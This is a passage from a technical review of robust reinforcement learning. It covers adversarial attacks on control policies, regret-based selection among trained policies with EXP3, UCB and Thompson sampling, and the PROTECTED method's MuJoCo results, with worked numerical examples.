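| Long route | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A policy trained at α = 0.1 takes the short route, and a policy trained at α = 0.5 takes the long one. The middle route is best only when α is between 0.25 and 0.375. At α = 0.3, the two trained policies each earn 7 and the middle route would earn 7.3, so even a selector that always picks the better policy earns 0.3 less than the middle route would. This shortfall is a simple case of the optimality gap, which Liu and colleagues define over all permitted attackers.

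More training strengths help only if they fall in the right place. Policies trained at 0.2 and 0.4 would take the same short and long routes as those trained at 0.1 and 0.5, so the grid {0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5} has the same gap as {0.1, 0.5}. One more policy trained at 0.3 would close the gap. The robustness profiles of the first two policies are straight lines that cross at 0.3, and they do not show that a third route exists.

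In this example, choosing the wrong trained policy causes a much larger loss than lacking the middle route. The short route loses 2 at α = 0.5, and the long route loses 2 at α = 0.1 and 3 with no adversary. Different payments would change the relative sizes of these losses, but a better selector can avoid only the loss from choosing the wrong policy. Removing the loss from the missing middle route requires a new policy.

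### How close together must the trained strengths be?

We can limit the loss from a coarse grid if we know how quickly returns change with strength. Suppose that changing the strength by some amount changes any policy's worst-case return by at most L times that amount. Let j be the test strength, k the nearest trained strength and d the distance between them. Policy A is the best possible policy at j, and policy B is the trained policy, which is the best possible at k. The argument has three steps:

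1. If we move policy A from strength j to strength k, its return falls by at most Ld.
2. At strength k, policy B earns at least as much as policy A, because B is the best policy there.
3. If we move policy B from strength k to strength j, its return falls by at most Ld.

Together these steps give

W(A, j) − W(B, j) ≤ 2Ld.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same argument for a policy that learns in an inaccurate simulator and then runs in the real environment. When strength is a ceiling and the floor holds, the bound improves to Ld because one of the two losses is zero. If k is above j, policy B loses nothing when it moves down to j, and if k is below j, policy A loses nothing when it moves down to k.

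The remaining problem is the size of L. Consider the takeover game in episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also studies takeover in episodes. Raising α by d gives the adversary control on an extra fraction d of occasions at each step. With m steps left, including the current one, at most m points are still available, so the extra interference at that step costs at most dm on average. Adding up these costs from m = H down to m = 1 gives

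d × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = d × H(H + 1)/2,

and therefore L ≤ H(H + 1)/2. This growth with the square of the episode length is familiar from the simulation lemma, a result about inaccurate models that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh.

For H = 10, L is at most 55. If the nearest trained strength is 0.1 away, the bound on the loss is 2 × 55 × 0.1 = 11. The maximum return is only 10, so this bound is uninformative. At a distance of 0.01, the bound is 1.1, which is useful. The floor halves these bounds to 5.5 and 0.55, but long episodes soon cancel that improvement. To guarantee that the loss is at most a tenth of the maximum return, the bound without the floor requires a distance of at most 0.1/(H + 1). For an episode of 1,000 steps, that is about 0.0001, and a designer would need about 5,000 policies to cover all values of α.

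The sum above counts some losses more than once, even though an agent that has already lost everything cannot lose more. Lobel and Parr correct for this and get a slightly lower limit. At H = 10 and d = 0.1, their formula limits the change in one policy's return to 4.1, compared with 5.5 from the simple sum.

A simple example shows that no general argument can do much better. An agent on a ledge earns 1 point for each step it keeps its balance, but it falls off permanently the first time the adversary takes over. With no adversary, it earns 10 points in ten steps. At α = 0.1 it earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9, and this drop is exactly the maximum that Lobel and Parr's formula allows. Suppose the agent could also choose, before the episode begins, a safe path that earns 9.9 points in total at every α. Training with no adversary would favour the ledge, which at α = 0.1 would earn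 about 4 points less than the safe path. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness of such bounds that improvements must come from changing what the training optimises, since a sharper analysis of the same training would gain little.

In most tasks, a single takeover does less damage than it does on the ledge. If one takeover can reduce the agent's expected total return by at most c points, the extra interference reduces it by at most dc at each step, so L ≤ cH. Suppose a robot can recover from any single interference after losing at most 1 point. In a ten-step episode, L is then at most 10, and the bound at a distance of 0.1 falls from 11 to 2. Two tasks of the same length may therefore need very different grids, depending on how well the agent can recover from a bad action.

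The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy at each strength. If the trained policy falls short of the best by e points at its own strength, the possible loss grows by e. Tessler and colleagues found that takeover training did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum. They suggest that a strong adversary may have prevented the agent from learning to balance the pole at all, or that settings chosen on Hopper didn't suit the new task. On Hopper, takeover training worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 in tests on robots of unfamiliar mass, but they found no clear relation between α and performance for the blended form. When policies trained at neighbouring strengths perform very differently, unreliable training may be the reason.

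### Why a slightly larger ε can ruin a policy

In the takeover game, a small increase in α gives the adversary only a little more control, so the return cannot jump. Under an observation attack, it can. In a version of the car example, the adversary can shift each reading by any amount up to ε, and the episode lasts 100 steps. The agent brakes whenever the reading is above 0.5. The true readings, 0.43 and 0.57, are both 0.07 from that threshold. For every ε below 0.07, the agent makes the right decision on every step and earns 100 points. Once ε exceeds 0.07, the adversary can push every reading across the threshold, and the agent earns nothing.

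| Observation budget ε | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake above 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always brake | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Always braking earns 50 points on average, because half of the steps have an obstacle. At ε = 0.08 no policy can guarantee more than that, since the adversary can show the agent 0.5 whether or not there is an obstacle. A policy trained at 0.06 therefore loses 50 points compared with the best policy at 0.08. It would lose just as much if trained at 0.069 and attacked at 0.071. No finite L can describe a jump like this, so the grid bound doesn't apply, however finely the designer spaces the training strengths.

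The fall is sharp because every reading lies at the same distance from the threshold. If the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.14, the threshold rule's return would decline steadily, to 50 points at ε = 0.07 and to 0 at ε = 0.14. Nie and colleagues call this distance the robust radius, which is the smallest change in the observation that changes the policy's decision. A policy's return under attack can stay flat while ε is smaller than nearly all of its robust radii, and then fall quickly if many of them are similar.

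Their Atari tests show that a guarantee at one ε implies little about a larger one. They measured the share of decisions that provably could not change at ε = 1/255. On Pong, the share was 100% for SA-DQN, which collapsed at 5/255, but only 89% for RADIAL-DQN, which didn't. On BankHeist, however, SA-DQN's score fell only from 1,238 with no attack to 1,130 at 5/255. Similar robust radii could explain the sudden loss on Pong. So could the rules of the game, because a single badly placed paddle can lose a point even if every other decision in the rally was right. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

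A wrong decision also does little harm if the alternatives are almost equally good. In the car example, two nearby readings require opposite actions, and the whole reward depends on the choice. In many control tasks, though, a small change in the state makes only a small difference to the rewards and to what happens next, so an agent close to its threshold loses little by choosing the wrong side. Liu and colleagues suggest that their negative result about adapting to unknown attackers might not apply to real tasks with this kind of smoothness, but they leave the question to future work. In a smooth task, a well-trained policy's return should fall gradually as ε grows, at a rate that depends on how quickly the value of each action changes from one state to the next.

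## Can an agent find the right policy from the rewards it receives?

After deployment, an agent usually can't measure the adversary's strength, but it can often measure its own return. Suppose the walking robot has both policy A (trained at α = 0.1) and policy B (trained at α = 0.3). It can alternate between them from one episode to the next and compare their returns. If the true strength is 0.3, A earns about 400 and B about 600, so after enough trials the robot can settle on B without knowing α. This is a bandit problem like the one in the reward-poisoning study, except that each option is a policy and each reward is the return from one episode. Liu and colleagues use this idea in a defence called PROTECTED, which trains a small set of policies in advance and then uses a selector that learns from the returns which policy to use.

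### Measuring what the selector loses

While the selector is still learning, it sometimes runs the wrong policy. Regret measures the cost. If the agent uses policy πₜ in episode t and the attacker uses νₜ, the regret after T episodes is

Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ) ].

Regret is the total reward that the best single policy would have earned against the attackers that appeared, minus what the agent earned. If the robot spends 100 episodes at α = 0.3 and uses A in 20 of them, earning 200 points less than the best policy each time, its regret is 4,000, or 40 per episode. Low regret keeps the agent's return close to that of the best fixed policy even when the attack is weak or absent, whereas training for the worst case only controls the return against the most damaging attacker.

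An agent can have low regret without keeping up with a changing attacker. Suppose there is no adversary for 50 episodes and then an adversary at α = 0.4 for another 50. Policy A would earn 55,000 points over the 100 episodes and policy B would earn 60,000, so an agent that always uses B has zero regret. An agent that switched from A to B halfway would earn 72,500.

### Why the choice has to be limited

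Ideally, the agent would have low regret compared with every policy. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve this efficiently. An efficient algorithm would keep its regret below a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, multiplied by T raised to a power less than 1, so that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

The proof uses a task that works like a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state. At each of H steps, one of two actions keeps it there and the other sends it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent earns a point if it is still in the good state at the end. The attacker replaces every observation with the same dummy state, so the agent can't see when it has made a mistake. It can only try whole sequences of actions, and only one of the 2ᴴ sequences earns the point. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 sequences,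 and trying them one at a time takes about half a million episodes on average.

This count assumes that the right action can differ from step to step and that the agent doesn't already know the combination. An agent trained in the same environment may know much of it. We should therefore read the proof as a limit on what an agent can learn from returns alone.

The remedy is to compare the agent only with the best policy in a finite set. An agent with five policies can learn fairly quickly which of them does best on the lock, although perhaps none of them opens it.

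### How EXP3 moves weight between policies

For the selector, Liu and colleagues use EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems in which an opponent may change the rewards at any time. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the K policies the same weight, 1/K.
2. Draw one policy at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and run it for a whole episode.
3. Divide the return by that policy's weight and add the result to the policy's score. Leave the other scores unchanged.
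4. Make each policy's new weight proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ is a learning rate, and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 corrects for how often the agent tries each policy. A policy with weight 0.2 runs in about one episode in five, so dividing by 0.2 makes each of its returns count five times. On average, its score then grows each episode by its true return, as it would if the policy ran every time.

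For example, suppose the agent chooses between policies A and B at α = 0.3, with returns divided by 1,000 and λ = 0.1. Both weights start at 0.5. If the agent draws A first, it earns 0.4, and A's score becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A's weight rises to 0.52, even though A is the worse policy, because the agent has no evidence about B yet. If the agent then draws B, whose weight is now 0.48, it earns 0.6. B's score becomes 0.6/0.48 = 1.25, and its weight rises to 0.51. After many episodes, B's score is far enough above A's that B has most of the weight.

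If the attacker is unknown but never changes, a simpler algorithm is enough. Upper confidence bound (UCB) tracks each policy's average return and adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that policy more. It always runs the policy with the highest total. UCB therefore retries policies with few trials, and runs policies that keep doing badly less and less often.

UCB has no such guarantee against a changing attacker, because an attacker that knows its rule can predict the next policy and prepare for it. EXP3 draws at random, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of attackers, but it can still be slow to react. Suppose the robot has spent 500 episodes without an adversary, where A earns 950 and B earns 700, and then the strength jumps to 0.4, where A earns 150 and B earns 500. A's score leads by about 125,000 points, and B gains 350 per episode, so B needs about 357 episodes on average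 to catch up. The wait can be longer if B's weight has become so small that the agent hardly ever draws it. Without its bonuses, UCB would drop A after about 228 episodes. A selector can react sooner by giving old returns less weight. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) does this for drones with a discounted form of Thompson sampling.

EXP3's guarantee also takes the sequence of attackers as given. If an attacker reacts to the agent's choices, a different policy would have faced different attacks, and ordinary regret doesn't account for this. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) instead compares the agent's reward with what the best fixed rule would have earned if attackers had reacted to that rule.

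### How many episodes it takes

If each step pays between 0 and 1, so that H is the highest possible return, EXP3's expected average regret against the best policy in the set is at most

2H √(K log K / T).

With five policies, K log K is about 8.05. After 800 episodes the bound is 2H√(8.05/800), or about 0.20H, and after 8,000 episodes it is about 0.06H:

| Policies in the set | Bound after 800 episodes | Bound after 8,000 episodes |
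|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13H | 0.04H |
| 5 | 0.20H | 0.06H |
| 7 | 0.26H | 0.08H |

Running ten times as many episodes reduces the bound only by a factor of about three. The bound falls to a tenth of the highest possible return after about 3,200 episodes for an agent with five policies, and after about 17 million for an agent with the 5,000 policies that the grid bound required for episodes of 1,000 steps. These are worst-case figures, and a selector may learn much faster when one policy is clearly better than the rest.

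The bound compares the agent only with policies in the set. To compare it with every possible policy, Liu and colleagues add the optimality gap:

For each adversary ν, the shortfall is the best return any policy can get against ν minus the best return a policy in the set can get against ν. The gap is the largest shortfall over all ν.

The average regret against the best possible policy is then at most 2H√(K log K / T) plus the gap. A larger set can reduce the gap, but the selector takes longer to learn which policy to use.

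The agent with three routes to its goal illustrates the trade-off. Suppose its set contains only the short and long routes, and the adversary uses one fixed strength between 0 and 0.5 and strikes whenever it can. The gap is then 0.3, which is how much the middle route would add at α = 0.3, and the highest possible return is 10. After 800 episodes, the total bound is 1.13 with two routes and 1.28 with all three, so adding the third route makes the guarantee worse. After 8,000 episodes, the bounds are 0.56 and 0.41, so adding it improves the guarantee. The two sets have equal bounds at about 1,800 episodes.

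The gap is larger if we include every attacker that the strength limit permits. An attacker with α = 0.5 could attack the bridge on the short route but leave the middle route alone. The middle route would then earn 8.5, the long one 7 and the short one 5, so the gap would be 1.5. It is therefore harder to cover every attacker up to some strength than to cover one attacker at every strength.

### Building the policy set

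If the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, a set that contains every deterministic policy has no gap. A policy that randomises is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy before the episode starts, and against any given attacker, the best of the policies it could draw earns at least as much as the randomised policy earns on average. But this set is far too large to use, and most of its policies are redundant. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mix of the other policies earns at least as much against every attacker.

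Their method builds a set from nothing by repeatedly adding the policy that the existing set covers least well. Given policies π₁ to πₖ, the next policy is the one that maximises

min over mixes w of π₁, …, πₖ [ max over ν of ( J(π, ν) − J(w, ν) ) ].

The inner maximum is the new policy's largest lead over a given mix, and the minimum selects the mix that keeps this lead smallest. An invented example with two attackers shows how the method proceeds:

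| Policy | Return against attacker 1 | Return against attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 9 |
| E | 7 | 7 |
| F | 5 | 5 |

The method starts with C, which has the highest single return against any attacker. It adds D next because D beats C by 7 points against attacker 2, while E's largest lead over C is 5 and F's is 3. An agent that uses C three-sevenths of the time and D the rest earns 6 against either attacker. E earns 7 against both, so the method adds E. F earns less than the mix against both attackers, so it is dominated and the method leaves it out.

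E is useful even though C beats it against attacker 1 and D beats it against attacker 2. If each episode has one of the two attackers, chosen at random, C and D both average 6, while E always earns 7.

Searching through all neural network policies and attackers is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues train a new policy and an attacker together. They repeatedly find the existing policy that does best against the current attacker, adjust the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that policy, and improve the new policy with PPO. The attacker therefore looks for conditions that the existing policies handle poorly and the new policy could handle well, rather than simply trying to minimise the agent's return.

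In the paper's experiments, the first policy trained for 5 million steps on Ant and 2.5 million on each of the other robots. Each later policy started from the one before it and trained for half as many steps as the first. A set of five took 15 million steps on Ant and 7.5 million on each of the others. The paper reports a total running time about twice that of earlier methods.

### When a small set is enough, and when it isn't

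For any tolerance δ above zero, the method reaches a gap of at most δ after finitely many policies. The proof sorts policies by their returns against each deterministic attacker, in intervals of width δ. There are finitely many such attackers and returns lie between 0 and H, so the number of interval combinations is finite. Eventually a new policy must fall into the same combination as an earlier one, which means it can't beat that policy by more than δ against any attacker. The method always picks the policy that adds the most, so no other policy can add more than δ either. If the best next policy is also unique at every step, the method finishes with at most one more policy than the smallest set with no gap.

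Both results assume that each step finds the exact optimum, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. The number of policies, though finite, may also be enormous. Liu and colleagues show this with a task that has only two states and two actions. At each step the environment picks a state at random, and the agent earns a point if its action matches the state. The attacker either shows the true state or swaps the two, so the agent should match the state it sees in the first case and do the opposite in the second. Over H steps there are 2ᴴ patterns of truth and swapping, each requiring a different policy. With fewer than 2ᴴ policies, the optimality gap is at least 1/4.

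For a ten-step episode, this means 1,024 policies. The theorem proves a gap of at least 1/4 for every smaller set, which is small beside the highest possible return of 10, but the gap can be larger. Suppose the set contains one policy that always trusts the observation and one that always does the opposite. If the attacker swaps the states on five chosen steps of the ten, both policies earn 5 while the best policy earns 10. The agent can't discover the pattern during an episode because the policies in this theory depend on past observations and actions but not on rewards.

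All of these attackers can swap two states, and they differ only in when they do it. A designer who only wants to cover a range of strengths has an easier problem if the attacker behaves predictably at each strength. The grid bound then limits the number of policies, provided that returns change smoothly with strength.

### Results on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED with a set of five policies on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, at the customary observation budgets (0.15 for Ant). They compared it with ATLA-PPO, the alternating training method Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021; PA-ATLA-PPO, which trains against a stronger learned attack called PA-AD; and WocaR-PPO, the PPO counterpart of WocaR-DQN. The tests covered no attack, random noise, an attack guided by an estimate of future return, and two learned attacks, the stronger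 of which was PA-AD.

PROTECTED had the highest return in 19 of the 20 combinations of robot and attack. The exception was the weaker learned attack on HalfCheetah, where WocaR earned 5,365 and PROTECTED 5,089. An appendix reports a useful control experiment, in which the three earlier policies form a policy set of their own and EXP3 chooses between them. The table gives the returns with no attack and under PA-AD:

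| Robot and attack | Best earlier method | EXP3 on three earlier policies | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, none | 3,616 | 3,624 | 3,652 |
| Hopper, PA-AD | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d, none | 4,178 | 4,193 | 6,319 |
| Walker2d, PA-AD | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah, none | 6,289 | 6,294 | 7,095 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-AD | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 |
| Ant, none | 5,596 | 5,617 | 5,769 |
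| Ant, PA-AD | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 |

Selecting among the earlier policies added almost nothing when there was no attack. Under the PA-AD attack, it added 436 points on Walker2d and fewer than 100 on the other robots. The set of earlier policies may have done better than its best member because an attacker that faces a set has to find one attack that hurts every member. Both sets used the same selector, so PROTECTED's much larger gains on Walker2d and Ant must come mainly from the policies themselves.

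Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary robust training often gets stuck on a mediocre policy, and that requiring each new policy to behave differently helps training escape. The returns in the table are medians over 21 training runs. When they compared the best runs instead, WocaR beat PROTECTED under PA-AD on Hopper (3,284 against 3,057) and matched it on HalfCheetah. This supports their explanation, at least on those two robots. It also means that part of the improvement does not come from adapting to the attacker. The same comparison lists PROTECTED's median on Walker2d as 4,239 instead of 5,803. The lower figure and its standard deviation match those of WocaR's best run, so it is probably a copying error.

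Against attackers that didn't change, the selector found the best policy within 800 episodes. The plots of the weights show seven policies, although the main results use five. With seven policies, the bound still allows an average regret of 0.26H after 800 episodes, so the selector learned faster than the theory guarantees. The returns in the main table are averages over only 50 episodes, so they presumably measure performance after the selector had settled and leave out the return lost while it was learning.

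Liu and colleagues also tested attacks on Ant that switch on and off. In one version, PA-AD attacks alternated with quiet periods, with cycle lengths from 100 to 1,000 episodes. In another, the attacker had a 20% to 80% chance of switching every 50 episodes. PROTECTED earned a higher average return than WocaR and PA-ATLA-PPO in every version, and its weights visibly shifted as attacks began and ended. These are the study's closest tests of a change in strength, since a quiet period is an attack of strength zero.

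But the comparison doesn't show how much the switching helped. On Ant, PROTECTED already earned more reward than the other two methods both with and without the attack, so it could have earned the most even with a slow selector. Comparing it with the best single policy from the same set would have measured the benefit of switching.

Larger sets helped only a little. Under PA-AD, sets of three, five and seven policies earned:

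| Robot | 3 policies | 5 policies | 7 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,675 | 2,896 | 2,910 |
| Walker2d | 5,783 | 5,803 | 5,930 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,382 | 4,411 | 4,428 |
| Ant | 4,303 | 4,312 | 4,338 |

Training seven policies instead of three raised the return by 9% on Hopper and by less than 3% on the other robots, while the standard deviations ranged from 161 to 1,031. It also doubles the bound on the selector's regret. A designer therefore has little reason to train more than three policies for these robots.

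### One strength, several attackers

For each robot, Liu and colleagues trained all the policies at a single adversary strength ε, but against different attackers within that budget. The results show that an agent can choose a good policy from its returns, but they don't show whether policies trained at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.15 would together handle an attack at 0.10.

The study includes one test over several values of ε, but only with random noise. The values ran from 0.1 to 1.0 on Hopper, 0.15 to 1.0 on Walker2d, 0.05 to 2.0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 to 2.0 on Ant. All but one of the 20 values were above the training budget, so the test almost entirely covers strengths outside the training range. As the noise grew, PROTECTED's return fell more slowly than the other methods' returns, except on Hopper, where all three methods were nearly equal under heavy noise. A learned attack at the same values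 of ε could produce a different ranking.

The HalfCheetah specialists in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* would be a good set of policies for the missing experiment, because their returns should differ enough for a selector to tell them apart.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) has no adversary, but it comes closer to the question of covering a range. It considers an environment with an unknown but fixed parameter, such as how much a motor slips. In its introductory example, the slip p lies between 0 and 1, the agent chooses a calibration c in steps of one eighth, and it succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With the single calibration 1/2, the agent can lose up to 1/4 compared with the best calibration. With the set {0, 1/2, 1} it loses at most 1/16, and with five evenly spaced calibrations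 at most 1/64. Halving the spacing divides the largest loss by four because the probability of failure is the square of the calibration error. The grid bound guarantees only that halving the spacing halves the loss, so a smooth task may need far fewer policies than that bound suggests.

Finding the best set of a given size is intractable in general, so Engelen and colleagues use a shortcut. They divide the range of two unknown parameters into 100 cells, compute the best policy for the middle of each cell and measure how much every policy loses in every cell. They then group policies with similar losses and keep one from each group. The table shows the largest loss they found for two of their four test problems, a data centre with unknown cooling conditions and a drone flying through unknown wind:

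| Policies in the set | Data centre (highest value 2,080) | Large drone task (highest value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.28 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Adding a second policy removed 73% of the loss in the data centre task and 87% in the drone task. But even a single policy lost less than 1% of the highest possible value, so these tasks give little idea of how a set of policies would perform where the wrong policy fails badly.

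These losses are for an agent that already knows which policy to use. To test whether an agent could find this out, Engelen and colleagues ran UCB on the data centre, treating each policy's return over 100 steps as one trial. With ten policies, only about half of the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials, but by then the recommended policy was almost as good as the best.

The same thing would happen with policies A and B. Suppose each policy's return varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 300. At α = 0.3 the policies differ by 200 points, and the robot would need about 18 episodes with each for that difference to be twice its standard error. At α = 0.2 they differ by only 40 points, and it would need about 450. The better policy is hard to identify near the strength where the two profiles cross, but choosing the wrong one there also loses the least return.

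### What later tests found

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, tested a version of PROTECTED that doesn't adapt after deployment. The difference from the full method should show how much the returns from earlier episodes help:

| Robot | No attack, without adaptation | No attack, with adaptation | PA-AD, without adaptation | PA-AD, with adaptation |
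|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,573 | 3,652 | 2,210 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 5,019 | 6,319 | 4,480 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,777 | 7,095 | 2,331 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 4,620 | 5,769 | 3,103 | 4,312 |

Without adaptation, the return under PA-AD was about a quarter lower on three robots and almost half lower on HalfCheetah. It was lower in every row, which suggests that choosing among policies matters once the set contains good ones.

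The size of the benefit is less certain. The figures with adaptation match those of Liu and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so they appear to come from the original paper. The comparison therefore combines results from two laboratories that trained their attackers separately. For WocaR on Walker2d under PA-AD, these laboratories report returns of 3,895 and 2,722, a difference almost as large as the apparent benefit of adaptation on that robot. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a return of 1,171 for WocaR on Hopper under the attack guided by estimated returns, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 3,277.

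Selecting a policy from rewards has also worked on a physical robot. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a bandit algorithm on a four-legged robot chose among an ordinary PPO policy and two policies trained to guard against bad outcomes to different degrees. Each episode lasted only ten time steps, so the algorithm could change policy while the robot was walking. On flat ground and on a ramp, it took at most 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes, to settle on the policy with the highest reward. On grass, it ruled out one policy but kept switching between the other two, whose rewards were similar and highly variable.

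Because each episode lasted only ten steps, the robot got about 500 chances to learn in two minutes of walking. At the same speed, 800 MuJoCo episodes of 1,000 steps would take more than five hours. But the reward over ten steps is a poorer guide to long-term performance, because a policy may score well briefly while leading the robot towards a fall. A policy may also score badly because the previous one left the robot in a bad position. The experiment also tested the robot on different surfaces, with seven trials on each, rather than against an attacker.

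### When trial episodes are expensive

The agent's average regret falls as it learns, but its total regret keeps growing. With five policies, the bound on total regret is about 160H after 800 episodes and 507H after 8,000. This may be acceptable for a recommendation system or a warehouse robot that can drop a box and try again. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't wait for a catastrophe before it adapts. They call the 800 episodes impractical in such settings and argue for their own alternative, a single policy that considers at every step which true state the attacker may be hiding. Under the PA-AD attack, this policy earned slightly more reward than the fully adapted PROTECTED on HalfCheetah and less on the other three robots.

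The problem is worst when policies differ mainly in how often they fail. Suppose the best of five policies crashes in 1% of episodes and the other four each crash in 5%. If the agent spends its first 100 episodes trying all five equally, it will crash about four times on average, compared with once if it had used only the best policy. If the returns are otherwise similar, a better selection method can't avoid these crashes, because the agent can only tell the policies apart by how often they crash.

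Some of the learning can happen before deployment. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies an agent that first tries its options without penalty and is penalized for mistakes only later, such as a robot that tests several controllers in a laboratory or simulator. A designer with a set of policies could use this phase to measure each policy's robustness profile and remove policies that are never the best. Also removing those whose worst-case return is unacceptable at the highest strength the designer expects would limit the harm from any later choice, but these tests can't show which strength the agent will meet.

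An agent can also learn about several policies from one trial. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026), a robot looks for objects in buildings and chooses among nine search strategies. After each search, it replays what it saw to estimate how the other strategies would have done. After 100 trials, its cumulative regret was 33.8% lower than with UCB. This works well for a building, which stays the same whichever way the robot searches. But an attacker may respond to what the agent does, so a replay can't show how it would have attacked a different policy.

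## Can an agent choose a policy without waiting for rewards?

A drone that shares its airspace with other aircraft can't spend 800 flights learning which policy to use. Panda and Guo (2025) propose a faster signal than episode returns in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (now titled *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace*). Their selector measures how far an attack shifts the policies' estimates of future reward, which it can calculate without completing a flight. They train policies at several values of α and argue that the drone can then adapt to attacks outside that set without retraining.

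### Five policies for one drone

The simulated drone starts near (0, 2, 5) and flies to a target at (10, 10, 5.5), past moving obstacles. It observes its position relative to the target and to the nearest obstacle, and that obstacle's velocity. A conventional path planner routes the drone around obstacles the way a stream flows around a rock, and the learned policy sets three of the planner's parameters. The reward favours short paths and penalises flying into an obstacle or too close to one.

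Panda and Guo train the policies with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that also trains a critic. The adversary disturbs those parameters through the blended form of the action share. Training starts at α = 0.1, and α increases in steps of 0.1.

Panda and Guo use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is, to decide where the list of policies ends. After each training run, they compare the entropy of the rewards during exploration, when the agent is trying actions, and exploitation, when it uses what it has learned. A large difference means that the learned behaviour earns more predictable rewards than the exploratory behaviour. The difference shrank roughly linearly as α grew. At α = 0.5, the rewards in the two phases no longer differed significantly, so Panda and Guo dropped that policy. The final set contains policies trained at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, plus an ordinary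 DDPG policy trained with no adversary.

This is a sensible check on whether training worked at all, but it only determines where the list stops. The spacing of 0.1 is fixed in advance, and the rule would not reveal a missing policy like the middle route in the earlier example. Entropy also ignores how high the rewards are, so a policy that crashes on every flight can have low entropy because its rewards are very predictable.

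### From value estimates to a score

To compare the policies, the agent attacks its own observation, searching within the budget ε for a false version that makes the ordinary policy do badly. The search uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the corner of the permitted range that lies furthest in the harmful direction and moves part of the way towards it. Each new point is an average of permitted points, so the search stays within the budget. As in the MuJoCo experiments, ε is measured in standard deviations of each reading, but the values here run from 0.5 to 2.5, far above the customary 0.05 to 0.15.

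The agent then collects two sets of value estimates, one from the ordinary policy's critic on clean observations and one from the critic of the policy being examined, on the attacked observations. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average amount we would have to move the numbers in one set to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length, we can sort both and average the absolute differences between entries at the same position.

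If dₖ is the distance for policy k and d_min is the smallest distance in the policy set, the success probability of policy k is

pₖ = m × d_min / dₖ,

where m is a multiplier between 0 and 1. An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the ordinary policy's critic gives the values 10, 8, 6 and 4 in four clean situations, and m = 0.9:

| Policy | Values under attack | Distance | Success probability |
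|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.225 |
| A (α = 0.1) | 7, 5, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| B (α = 0.3) | 9, 6, 5, 3 | 1.25 | 0.9 |

The differences for policy B are 1, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.25. This is the smallest distance in the table, so policy B's success probability equals the multiplier. It would still equal the multiplier if every distance were a hundred times larger. The drone can therefore use the score to rank the policies, but not to detect that all of them are failing.

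### One step of discounted Thompson sampling

The selector treats these probabilities as the hidden success rates of a bandit problem. For every policy it keeps a count of successes, S, and a count of failures, F. Each step has four parts:

1. For each policy, draw a random number from a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. This distribution describes which success rates are plausible given the counts.
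2. Use the policy with the highest draw.
3. Record a success with probability pₖ for the policy used, and otherwise a failure.
4. Multiply all the counts of all the policies by 0.8, then add 1 to S or F for the policy used.

The 1s in the first part reflect the common starting assumption that every success rate is equally plausible before any trials. Panda and Guo leave these values adjustable, and they chose the discount of 0.8 themselves.

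Suppose policy A has S = 1 and F = 1, and policy B has S = 2 and F = 0.5. The selector draws 0.58 for A and 0.71 for B, so it uses B, which succeeds. B's counts become 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its average plausible success rate rises from 0.67 to 0.72. A failure would have lowered it to 0.52. Both of A's counts fall to 0.8. Its average stays at 0.5, but the standard deviation of its draws grows from 0.224 to 0.233, so A is slightly more likely to get a high draw.

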